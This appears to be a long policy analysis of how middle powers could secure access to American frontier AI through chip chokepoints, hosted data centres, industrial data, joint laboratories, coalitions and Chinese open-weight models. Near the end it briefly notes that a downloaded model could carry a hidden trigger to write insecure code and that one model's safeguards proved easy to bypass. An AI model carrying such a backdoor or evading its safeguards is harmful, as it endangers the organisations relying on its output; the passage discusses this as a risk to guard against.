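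The Netherlands has tried both cooperation and protest. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, hoping to convince Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Faisal reports that if the bill passes, the government will formally ask Washington not to enforce it. Supporters of the bill hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December.

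ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, so losing those sales would seriously hurt the company but not put it out of business. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected the restrictions.

### Should a country specialise in a bottleneck?

Leicht's roadmap recommends that middle powers avoid a race to build frontier models and buy only enough compute for their most important uses. Instead, they should find a sector that limits what AI can achieve in the real world, make it competitive, and use it in negotiations. Candidates include the compute supply chain, robotics, industrial data and manufacturing capacity.

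The reasoning is that AI multiplies what an economy or army can already do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has industrial capacity of 100, an ally has 40, and AI triples the output of both. The ally then adds 120 to the 300 that the United States can produce alone. If the United States is barely ahead of China, it has good reason to trade access to its models for that contribution. A country can therefore use its specialisation to offer something as well as to threaten. Leicht advises countries to strike such deals early.

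Chatham House similarly recommends that countries concentrate investment in one or two areas and sign formal deals that exchange their speciality for long-term access. It also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

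Building a new ASML would take far longer than most forecasts of frontier AI allow, so a country that wants leverage by 2030 has to strengthen something it already has. Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984, and government subsidies paid for about half its research in the early years. TSMC was founded in 1987.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way around it. *Hard Then, Harder Now (2025)* compares present controls with those of CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and concludes that technology controls probably weaken over time. Huawei recovered from American restrictions by developing more of its own technology. guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee sting because it works only once. The United States would start from a better position than China did, because it already controls much of the technology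 inside ASML's machines.

Moving chip production to the United States is a greater danger to Taiwan and South Korea than to the Netherlands. The US CHIPS and Science Act provided more than $50 billion to build advanced factories in the country, where TSMC, Samsung and Intel are expanding. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States can make enough chips at home, it will have less reason to defend Taiwan. But factories in Arizona still need lithography machines, so the move would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and a more direct customer of the Dutch company ASML.

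Taiwan also faces the risk that China will seize its factories. ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to disable the EUV machines remotely after an invasion. Even if neither company used it, the machines would soon stop producing advanced chips without foreign parts, software and engineers. That may deter China, but it doesn't give Taiwan leverage over the United States.

A government also has to make a private company cooperate. In 2023, Dutch officials were surprised by how many machines ASML had shipped to China. A government that cannot track a leading national company's exports would struggle to run a precise campaign of delays. guywj adds that founders might start their firms elsewhere if companies came to fear such campaigns.

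Specialisation can still be a good investment despite these risks. ASML made a €5 billion profit in the third quarter of 2026, which benefits the Netherlands whether or not the country gains influence over American AI policy. The risks are a reason to choose sectors that would pay for themselves even if they brought no political influence.

### Which chokepoints are most usable?

Dylan proposes three conditions for leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace the asset easily, it must lose more than the middle power if supply stops, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. No chokepoint clearly meets all three, but some come closer than others.

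| Rank | Chokepoint | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dutch and German lithography | Hardest to replace, with more orders than ASML can fill | Slow effect; American light source |
| 2 | Japanese materials | Small exports that stop much larger production | Substitutes within a few years; reliance on US defence |
| 3 | South Korean HBM | Fast effect on new AI chips | Very costly to South Korea; Micron would gain |
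| 4 | Taiwanese fabrication and packaging | Fastest and largest effect | Taiwan relies on the United States for its survival |

Lithography comes first because a delay can be small, cheap and easy to reverse, and because the Netherlands and Germany have the rest of the EU behind them. The two countries still need to act together, since either could undermine the other by continuing to cooperate with Washington. They are better placed to resist new American demands or bargain over future supply than to respond to an overnight cutoff.

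Japan ranks above South Korea, despite its smaller market share, because it would lose less by withholding exports. Photoresist costs very little compared with the chips it helps to make, so Japan could cause losses far larger than the sales it gave up. South Korea would have to give up sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), one of its most valuable exports, while its customers signed long-term contracts with Micron. South Korea could move ahead if HBM became so scarce that buyers had no other supplier.

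Taiwan has the second-largest share of the four and the least usable leverage. A halt in TSMC's exports would do more immediate harm to American AI than anything the Dutch could do, but Taipei could hardly threaten the country it relies on to deter an invasion. Taiwan's factories do give the United States a reason to protect it.

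## Can data centres, contracts and industrial data secure access?

A government that cannot safely threaten Washington can still give American companies a stake in its access to AI. If Microsoft or OpenAI has billions of dollars invested in a country's data centres and factories, cutting off that access hurts the company too, and its lobbyists will argue against it without the government having to make a threat. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, makes a similar argument to the EU, saying that an American firm ordered to act against an ally would probably resist, litigate and delay.

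In June 2026 Anthropic argued with officials but obeyed the order within hours, and a customer, not Anthropic, filed the lawsuit. Resistance by companies is therefore more likely to prevent or shorten an order than to keep a model running while the order is in force.

### What each side promises

In a compute-for-access deal, a country offers sites, energy or permits for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It may add tax relief or agree to buy some of the capacity. The company might promise to release new models there on the same day as in the United States, reserve a share of the site's chips for local customers, and cap its prices. A promise of "advanced AI" with no release dates would allow the company to supply last year's model. The cloud company usually owns the chips and the developer owns the model, so a promise from one does not bind the other.

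If the company breaks its promise, the usual remedy is money, which does not restore a hospital's access to the model. A host could ask for more, such as the right to take over the reserved chips and run a different model on them.

No contract can authorise what American export law forbids. Suppliers commonly include a clause that excuses them if a government order prevents delivery, which would leave the host country with neither the model nor compensation. The host could require the company to repay its subsidies even if the US government caused the breach. The company could then cite a specific loss when lobbying the White House, but it would charge for taking on a risk it cannot control. Only the US government can promise not to use its own powers, and a later president or Congress could withdraw that promise.

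In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that governments should negotiate national framework agreements with developers, because ordinary subscriptions let young companies set prices and terms, which they keep changing. He finds most of OpenAI's existing deals with countries too limited to supply a whole economy. The technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what he has in mind, but it has stalled.

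### A one-gigawatt site

All the figures in this example are assumptions except the number of chips. A 100-megawatt site holds about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), so a one-gigawatt site would hold about 350,000. The example one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, with $35 billion for chips and other computing equipment and $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. It earns $12 billion a year, and closing it would save $2 billion in running costs.

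The host provides $1 billion in tax relief and grid works at the start and discounts electricity by $20 per megawatt-hour. Running all year, the site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the discount costs about $175 million a year. Over five years, the total cost to the host is roughly $1.9 billion.

| Event | The company loses | The host loses |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bars the host's residents from the model; the site keeps running | $3 billion a year if they provide a quarter of its revenue; $0.6 billion if other buyers will pay 80% of the price | Access to the model |
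| The host closes the site and lets the chips leave | $10 billion a year until the chips run elsewhere, plus up to $15 billion for new buildings | Its subsidy, tax revenue and jobs, and some future investors |
| The host closes the site and keeps the chips | Up to $50 billion to replace the site | All of that, and probably American retaliation |

Hosting alone adds little leverage, because a data centre near Frankfurt can still serve customers in other countries if Germans lose access. The operator stands to lose a lot only if the host might close the site. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote Europe 2031, called compute on European soil a strong bargaining chip because Europe could in theory shut it down.

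A shortage of chips makes that threat stronger, because a developer cannot easily replace 350,000 chips hosted in a country. It also weakens the country's position as a buyer, because a developer with scarce capacity can easily replace a customer who leaves.

But closing the site would be an open confrontation, and it would hurt the host country too. If European governments had shut American data centres in protest in June, their citizens might have lost access to the American models that were still available.

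The host's bargaining position also changes over time. Before construction, the company can demand generous terms because it can still build elsewhere. Once it has spent the money, the host is in the stronger position, a shift that economists who study mines and oilfields call the "obsolescing bargain". This advantage is short-lived because chips lose value quickly. If they lose a fifth of their original value each year, the $35 billion of equipment is worth $14 billion after three years, and the host's leverage shrinks with it unless the company keeps installing new chips.

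### Fifteen per cent of the world's compute

*Europe 2031* proposes this kind of deal on a continental scale. It recommends that Europe host tens of gigawatts of compute, with American partners if necessary, on terms that keep the sites under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models. It also recommends the coalition of middle powers, Danish-style labour-market reform, support for robotics and industrial AI, and a hopeful account of what AI could do for society.

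The target for 2031 is 15% of world compute. Responding to an EU consultation, RAND, an American research organisation, similarly advised the EU to pursue "strategic indispensability" and set its targets as a share of global capacity. Negele led work on European frontier AI at RAND, so the two proposals are probably not independent.

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has written the fullest criticism. In the scenario's forecast, 15% means 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, data centres with that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany used in 2024. Because Europe starts behind on power prices, grid connections and permits, Kaltheuner expects American cloud companies to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as they already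 do from American states.

The authors expect Europe to reach almost 21 gigawatts without special effort, so the target requires about 34 more. At the $50 billion per gigawatt assumed above, that would cost $1.7 trillion, and a subsidy like the one in the example would add up to about $64 billion. Negele replies that the money should come mostly from private investors, including Americans, who will build the compute somewhere anyway. The Centre for Future Generations also argues that faster permits attract private investment without much public spending. However, The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, warns that Europe may also have to offer subsidies or softer ownership terms, which could cancel out the gains.

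Kaltheuner also asks what the compute would be for. Frontier models need specialised chips, not the ordinary cloud servers that most European firms use. She compares the plan to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". Negele answers that compute would still matter if models became interchangeable, because it determines how much AI a country can run. He is right that the same chips can run open-weight models. But if Amazon or Microsoft owns the chips, that company decides what they run, unless the contract gives Europe a share to use as it likes.

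Her sharpest objection is to the promised guarantees. In the scenario, an ordinary executive decision cuts Europe's compute allocation, and she sees no legal guarantee that could prevent it. In her discussion with Negele, she recalled the belief that the energy trade made a conflict with Russia too expensive for Moscow. A defender of the plan could answer that the fictional Europe loses its allocation because it hosts so little compute. That is fair, but it makes the plan depend on how much compute is enough. Europe 2031 says that anyone would "think twice" about cutting off a continent with half the world's compute. A 15 per cent share would be a much weaker deterrent, particularly if American firms owned most of it.

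### The UAE's arrangement

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with such a deal. American officials had worried for years that advanced chips there might help China. According to the CEPA think tank, the Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the country in 2024 on the condition that G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

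In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt first phase and nuclear, solar and gas power for the campus. It also says the compute is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so the Emirates offered land and energy for capacity that would mainly serve those companies' customers.

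Progress was slow until July 2026, when Commerce relaxed its controls. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) now allows advanced AI chips to be supplied without a licence to Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. No other Middle Eastern state, not even Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

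The United States still controls the Emirates' access in several ways. Every other Emirati company, including state-owned ones, still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the rule widens exceptions for named recipients and does not abolish licensing. Restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and the firm must apply again if it has not become an American company by then. Commerce issued the rule without public comment and could probably withdraw it in the same way.

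The rule also concerns chips and gives the Emirates no right to any model. G42 may host frontier models if their developers agree, but the rule does not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received. The campus plan was already a year old when that letter arrived, yet the Emirates lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

It is hard to tell how much the data centres contributed to the July decision. The rule itself cites military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, had also used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm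 MGX* (2026) reports that the rule promises MGX favourable treatment on chip licences, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick testify about it. This does not prove that money bought the decision. Germany or Canada could copy the campus, but not most of these other factors.

Leber and colleagues think the Emirates got a remarkable bargain, since they made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, but that the decision may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. The campus is also growing slowly. According to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, two buildings were complete in December 2026. Their combined capacity of 200 megawatts is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the plan. War has damaged data centres in the region and discouraged investors. The Gulf's plans also rely heavily on one chip supplier, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s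 $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, described that supplier's troubles in November as a threat to those plans.

### Buying shares

A rich country can also invest in AI companies. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns more than 1% of both Microsoft and Nvidia. Shares are a reasonable hedge because if AI moves profits from Norway to the United States, some of them come back to Norwegians.

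Minority stakes in AI companies are weak leverage. MGX's stake did not keep Anthropic's models running in Abu Dhabi in June. A minority shareholder cannot make a company defy an export control, and the US government can review foreign stakes in sensitive technology and limit the investor's access to information. The company has also already spent the investor's money, so a threat to sell the shares would matter only if the sale frightened other investors. Refusing to join the next funding round would matter only if nobody else would fill the gap.

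Investment could provide leverage if a company needed it and could not get it elsewhere. For example, if a developer could not build fast enough at home, a fund that paid for both a power station and a data centre could demand capacity in return. This would be a compute-for-access deal in which the host risks its own money.

### Factories and machine data

Leicht now considers data centres alone a poor basis for leverage. In his essay "Alliance Engine", he proposes that allies also offer their factories and industrial data. American developers have the models but lack much of the machinery, production data and engineering experience needed to use them in manufacturing. Europe, Japan and South Korea have plenty of all three. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described the aim as integrated supply chains across the alliance, in which each country does what it is good at.

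His main critic is the economist Cristina Caffarra, who summarises the proposal before attacking it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). Under the proposal, governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures between manufacturers and American laboratories, and relax rules on industrial data. The manufacturers would take a share of the growth. Because the laboratories would also come to depend on the factories, neither side could seize all the gains, and the laboratories would have a reason to oppose a cutoff of access.

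Caffarra replies that the gains go to the party with more bargaining power, which depends on how well each side could do without a deal. To be useful in a factory, a model needs access to designs, prices, customer contracts and correspondence. Once staff and machines rely on the model, dropping it becomes very expensive. Caffarra also doubts that the data would stay local, or that any contract would hold as circumstances changed.

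A hypothetical example shows why the outside option matters. A factory earns 7 a year with an open-weight model and 10 with a frontier model. It splits the gain of 3 evenly with the frontier model's owner, so the factory keeps 8.5 and the owner gets 1.5. Deep integration raises the total to 12, but the factory has rebuilt everything around the frontier model and would now earn only 2 without it. Splitting the gain of 10 evenly leaves the factory with 7, less than before integration, and gives the owner 5. If the factory had kept its data and software portable, so that it could still earn 6 without the model, it would keep 9 and the owner would get 3. Both would be better off than before integration, but the owner would prefer the factory to be locked in.

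The factory may get less than an even split, because a developer with a thousand industrial customers would lose little if one left. Caffarra compares this to app stores, where two companies set terms for the makers of about two million apps.

The parallel is imperfect because app makers had almost no other way to reach phone users, whereas a large manufacturer can choose among several American developers and a growing number of open-weight models. Siemens also has stronger legal resources than most app makers. Leicht's case is strongest where a firm owns data that nobody else has and the developer needs continued access to it. If the model permanently retains what it learns from a factory's data, the factory gives up its leverage when it sells the data, and Caffarra's objection is hard to answer.

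Germany is trying both approaches. In October 2026 the federal government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI for industry (Daws, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*, 2026). A year earlier Siemens had formed an alliance with machine builders such as Trumpf to pool anonymised machine data and train their own model (Hannover Messe, *'Deutschland-Tempo' for industrial AI*, 2025). If that model is even moderately good, the alliance's members will have an alternative when an American supplier raises its prices. Deutsche Telekom's new Industrial AI Cloud in Munich is meant to reduce reliance on American computing providers, although its chips come from Nvidia (DW, *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China*, 2026).

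Brookings also considers industrial AI the most realistic opportunity for middle powers. China is already strong in this field, so Brookings advises them to concentrate on uses where customers care about jurisdiction, security and reliability.

### Keeping a way out

In his import framework, Leicht distinguishes three dangers that call for different remedies: a supplier may raise its prices, reduce supply when compute is short, or cut a country off entirely. He warns that protection against price rises does little against a cutoff, and that building a fully independent set of models and data centres is an absurdly expensive way to deal with price rises.

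| Remedy | Most useful against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Price rises, or one company's withdrawal | An American order can cover them all |
| Portability | Lock-in to one model or cloud | Needs a good enough substitute |
| Reserved local capacity | Shortages | The chips' owner or Washington may still interfere |
| Local copy of the weights | A sudden cutoff | Ages within months |
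| Staged investment | Broken promises | Works only while the company wants the next stage |

Portability is the cheapest of these and helps in almost every case. A hospital can keep its records in standard formats, write software that works with more than one model, and regularly test whether it can switch. ICLE also suggests encryption with keys that the customer holds, though that helps only against monitoring. Using several suppliers also helps with shortages if their data centres are in different places, and Leicht suggests mixing capacity from the Gulf, Norway and local sites.

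Of the remedies here, only a local copy of a frontier model's weights, on servers that the host controls, could keep the same model running after an order like the one in June. Developers will resist because a copy abroad gives thieves another target, and Washington could forbid the transfer. Without updates, the copy would also be no better than a free open-weight model within months. Those months could be well worth having for a bank's security team, but they would rarely justify the cost for a manufacturer. Leicht therefore recommends secure national infrastructure only for security work, with a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback for everyone else.

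Staged investment lets a host country test a company's promises before giving away all it has to offer. A country with a gigawatt to spare could offer it in five stages of 200 megawatts and tie each permit to what the company had delivered so far, such as access to new models on the same dates as American customers and the agreed share of capacity. If Washington blocked access after the second stage, the host would still have 600 megawatts to bargain with, and the company would have a reason to ask for an exemption. But companies will want firm commitments for the whole site because power and land are hard to find, and a host that insists on stages may lose the project to one that does not. Washington already deals with the Emirates this way, since G42's approval lasts only until April.

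## Could they pool resources or find another supplier?

Even with contracts and data centres, a country still buys its best models from American companies. It could further reduce what it would lose in a cutoff by developing models with other middle powers or by using Chinese ones, but neither option would by itself give it anything to withhold from Washington.

### A joint frontier developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, argues that mid-sized economies cannot overcome the American lead individually and proposes a multinational partnership. Just after the June order, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

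| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid works | $13 billion |
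| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht describes these figures as informed guesses and says the chip estimates could be far off. The chips would draw five to six gigawatts, up to three times Europe's current AI capacity.

Staff would cost so much because the project needs people who already know how American laboratories work. About 150 senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year each, and another $10 billion would replace the shares that recruits lose by leaving their employers. Leicht calls this recruitment "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to work less well as laboratories keep their teams apart and AI agents do more of the research.

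He thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. $125 billion a year would be roughly half a per cent of their combined GDP, which is a lot for one project but less than governments spent on the pandemic. The members would own the laboratory, much as European governments once owned Airbus, and could sell shares later.

Leicht still expects that "none of this will happen". Finance ministries would have to borrow for a project without clear customers, and Washington could stop it by blocking exports of Nvidia's chips. In return, the coalition could threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory, and Nvidia might support the coalition in Washington. But if the coalition used this leverage to protect the project, it could not also use it to bargain for access to American models.

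The project would also need American coding agents until it had built its own. If everything went well, it might deploy a frontier model two years after its launch, and by then voters could have turned against the project. A later launch would also cost more, and Leicht estimates that a launch in December 2026 would already cost about $600 billion.

A cheaper plan is to build a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the best models. Leicht thinks this would fail when a country needed it most. If Washington keeps the best models secret, a follower cannot study or distil them and will probably fall further behind. If the models stay on sale, buying them costs less than copying them. A developer that worked independently and finished four months behind the leaders would cost almost as much as a frontier laboratory and never have the best product to sell.

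In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht added that Washington would dislike an open-weight follower too, because it would give every hostile group the latest capabilities within four months and undercut American companies' sales.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. There are also situations that Leicht's argument passes over. In June, a model that had been on sale disappeared for less than three weeks, and a follower would have been a good stopgap. It would also protect its owners if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. But good open-weight models already exist, so a European follower would mainly add trust and continuity. Those are worth paying for, though not on the scale of a frontier project, and Leicht himself supports encouraging followers through ordinary economic policy.

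### Attracting an American laboratory

After Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026, some Europeans suggested inviting the company to move to Europe. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* explains why it could not. Anthropic was getting about a million chips from a single Amazon project in the United States, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 in total. If the company left, Washington could bar it from using its American data centres remotely. Anthropic would also have to find investors outside New York just as it was preparing to go public.

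Moving the laboratory would also mean exporting its models' weights, which the Commerce Department might block. In the June order, the department showed it was willing to restrict even foreigners who only wanted to use the models.

A public invitation could even hurt Anthropic, which would have to reject it loudly to avoid looking disloyal. Leicht prefers a gradual approach in which allied countries try to attract a sizeable minority of a developer's computing and business. They could offer government contracts, tax relief, quick permits and copyright rules as permissive as American ones. If the developer then broke a promise of access, the host could act against its local assets. Leicht compares this leverage to that of oil exporters, since a group of countries able to take 10% of the world's AI computing offline could raise prices everywhere.

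This has the same weakness as a data-centre deal, because the host has to be willing to shut something down. The main difference is that researchers, intellectual property and taxable profits might move as well as chips. That would help a country whose income tax revenue fell as AI replaced workers, but only a few members of a coalition would host the offices, and the others would want a share of the revenue. Washington would also need to believe that the company was expanding rather than leaving.

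### Sharing some layers and buying others

Brookings proposes a more modest plan called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would still buy American chips and models. Countries that contributed money, energy, data or purchases would receive matching rights to the results. Major decisions would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

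The proposal relies heavily on joint procurement. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they committed 1% of that to AI systems from coalition members, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders. That is twice the public money in the EU's current tender for "gigafactories", its planned large AI data centres. Suppliers can borrow against signed orders, and governments would not need to agree on a new EU tax. European, Japanese and South Korean firms could bid for public contracts in one another's markets.

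Brookings contrasts two European projects to show why firm orders matter. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and customers who had committed to buy its aircraft. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, never produced a rival to the American clouds. It had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

Fortune (2026) reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands have already moved parts of their public sectors off Microsoft. But office software is easier to replace than a frontier model, and if a government makes a hospital buy a worse model, the hospital bears the consequences. World trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. Brookings estimates that the whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, and concedes that existing European and national funds could plausibly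 provide only tens of billions.

### What had money behind it by December 2026

South Korea has made the most progress in building its own models. Its developers made four models in the first half of 2026 that joined Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Brookings. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Those counts measure activity more than quality. The Korean models are still weaker than the best American and Chinese ones, but they work, and the country has engineers who know how to train them.

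Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra, but its models for robots and factories would not replace Claude or GPT in an office even if they succeeded.

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is paying ten European teams to look for a new kind of AI model. Each can receive up to €26.5 million from a total of €125 million, so at most four could get the full amount (SPRIND 2026). The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* explains that competing with today's methods would cost more than European governments can pay, but a new method could favour whoever starts early. Leicht considers such bets worthwhile but unlikely to succeed. If a better method exists, an American laboratory with far more chips and staff will probably find it first.

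On 2 December seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it "historic". Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), and governments will provide computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

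Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the laboratory will get 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4% of the number in Leicht's plan. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI has about a billion dollars to cover several years of work, so it may produce good research but could hardly replace an American supplier.

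It is also late. France, Germany and the European Commission announced what appears to be the same project in November 2025, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the launch was planned for late March. Eight large European companies also pledged to work together on AI projects at the Paris summit where EFAI began, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

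| Project | In place by early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean national models | Working models | Parity with the frontier |
| Noetra, Japan | 44 investors | Main models around fiscal years 2028 and 2030 |
| SPRIND challenge, Germany | Ten teams at work since July | A method that can compete |
| EFAI, seven European countries | Pledges of money and computing time | Start of work in 2027 |
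| EU gigafactories | An open tender with up to €10 billion in public money | First sites around mid-2028 |

Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 chips, according to EUbusiness. Even if the EU built all seven, they would together have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan, and many users would share them.

Britain has called for cooperation with other countries while also spending money on AI at home. Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan* reports that Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest, and that the government has set aside £100 million to buy chips for public data centres. Liu (2026) writes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the unit works like a venture capital firm. One of its investments is in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew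 out of Google DeepMind. That investment may help British science, but it does little to reduce Britain's dependence on American AI companies.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to bring other middle powers together. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) suggests using Britain's G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI. Those safeguards would need American and Chinese agreement, and the proposal is more about influence over AI development than about the supply of models.

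Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, which is a political framework for cooperation rather than a joint laboratory. Its closest commercial counterpart is the link between the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Leicht would absorb their staff into a joint project but would not build it around the companies, because neither they nor France's Mistral has come close to the frontier. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister toured Europe in September, apparently in search of an AI "workaround".

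### Why a coalition might break

Suppose three countries start a project that fails if any of them leaves. If all three stay, each gains a net 5, so the project is worth 15 to the group. Washington can end it by offering one member a separate deal worth only 6, because that member does better by leaving. The other two then lose their gains.

If members mistrust each other, a smaller American offer can draw one of them away. Suppose each member would gain 5 if the project succeeded and lose 4 if it collapsed, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that each of its two partners will leave. The chance that both stay is 64%, so the member expects to gain only about 1.8 (0.64 × 5 − 0.36 × 4) by staying. An American offer worth 2 would then be enough to persuade it to leave.

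The United States already makes separate offers to middle powers. On 17 November 2026, Japan and Australia joined the United States and India in backing a scheme to widen "trusted" AI access in the Indo-Pacific, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026). The scheme gives Japan another reason to value its own arrangement with the United States, though it does not forbid Japan from working with Europe. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join a frontier project, since each still hopes to do better alone.

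Threats can have the same effect as offers. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters in August, that tells countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a project by middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent it. If a country would lose 3 by leaving Pax Silica, Washington could threaten to exclude it and offer a deal worth only 3, and have as much influence as it would with an offer of 6 and no threat.

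Members could make leaving more expensive. Leicht proposes that they pay in most of the money at the start, with no right to take it back. If a member forfeited 4 by leaving, the American offer would have to exceed 9. But a government that doubts its partners will be reluctant to pay in money it cannot recover.

The other two members could also compensate the one that Washington is courting. They gain 10 between them, so they could give up almost all of that to keep the third member and still benefit. Washington would then have to offer more than 15. In practice, governments would argue over who pays, and every member would have a reason to exaggerate what Washington had offered it.

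The Brookings plan is safer than one that needs every member to stay, because Europe could keep a shared data centre running if South Korea left. The plan would also make access to shared models and foreign public contracts depend on continued contributions, so a member that left would lose these benefits year after year.

American unreliability also helps hold a coalition together. If a country saw an even chance of Washington withdrawing a deal worth 8, and a withdrawn deal were worth nothing, it would value the deal at 4 and stay in the coalition. Britain's stalled technology deal gives countries reason for such doubts. Another cutoff like the one in June might therefore do more to keep members in the coalition than any clause in its treaty.

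### Chinese models

A ministry that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers does not need China's consent to keep using it. If the ministry used the developer's online service instead, it would replace its dependence on the United States with dependence on China. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app and South Korea suspended new downloads of it because of how the company handled personal data. People in both countries could still run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers.

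Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, with relatively little risk if they are open. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that American export controls cannot cut off their supply. Chinese models are also only months behind the best publicly available ones, and a ministry can download an open model before it needs it.

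Running a model locally does not make it safe. Its developer could have trained it to write insecure code under rare conditions, and no test can rule this out. It may repeat Chinese censorship, and its safeguards may be easy to bypass, as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3. Users can limit these risks by keeping the model off the internet and checking the code it writes, which is manageable for a town hall drafting letters but much harder for an electricity grid operator. Brookings expects regulators and insurers to reject Chinese systems in critical processes however cheap they are, though it favors using open-weight models wherever a country can adapt them cheaply and securely.

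The users most likely to lose access to American models, such as military planners and cyber defenders, are also the least able to switch to Chinese ones, because a hidden flaw would do the most damage in their work. Chinese open-weight models are a better fallback for offices and manufacturers.

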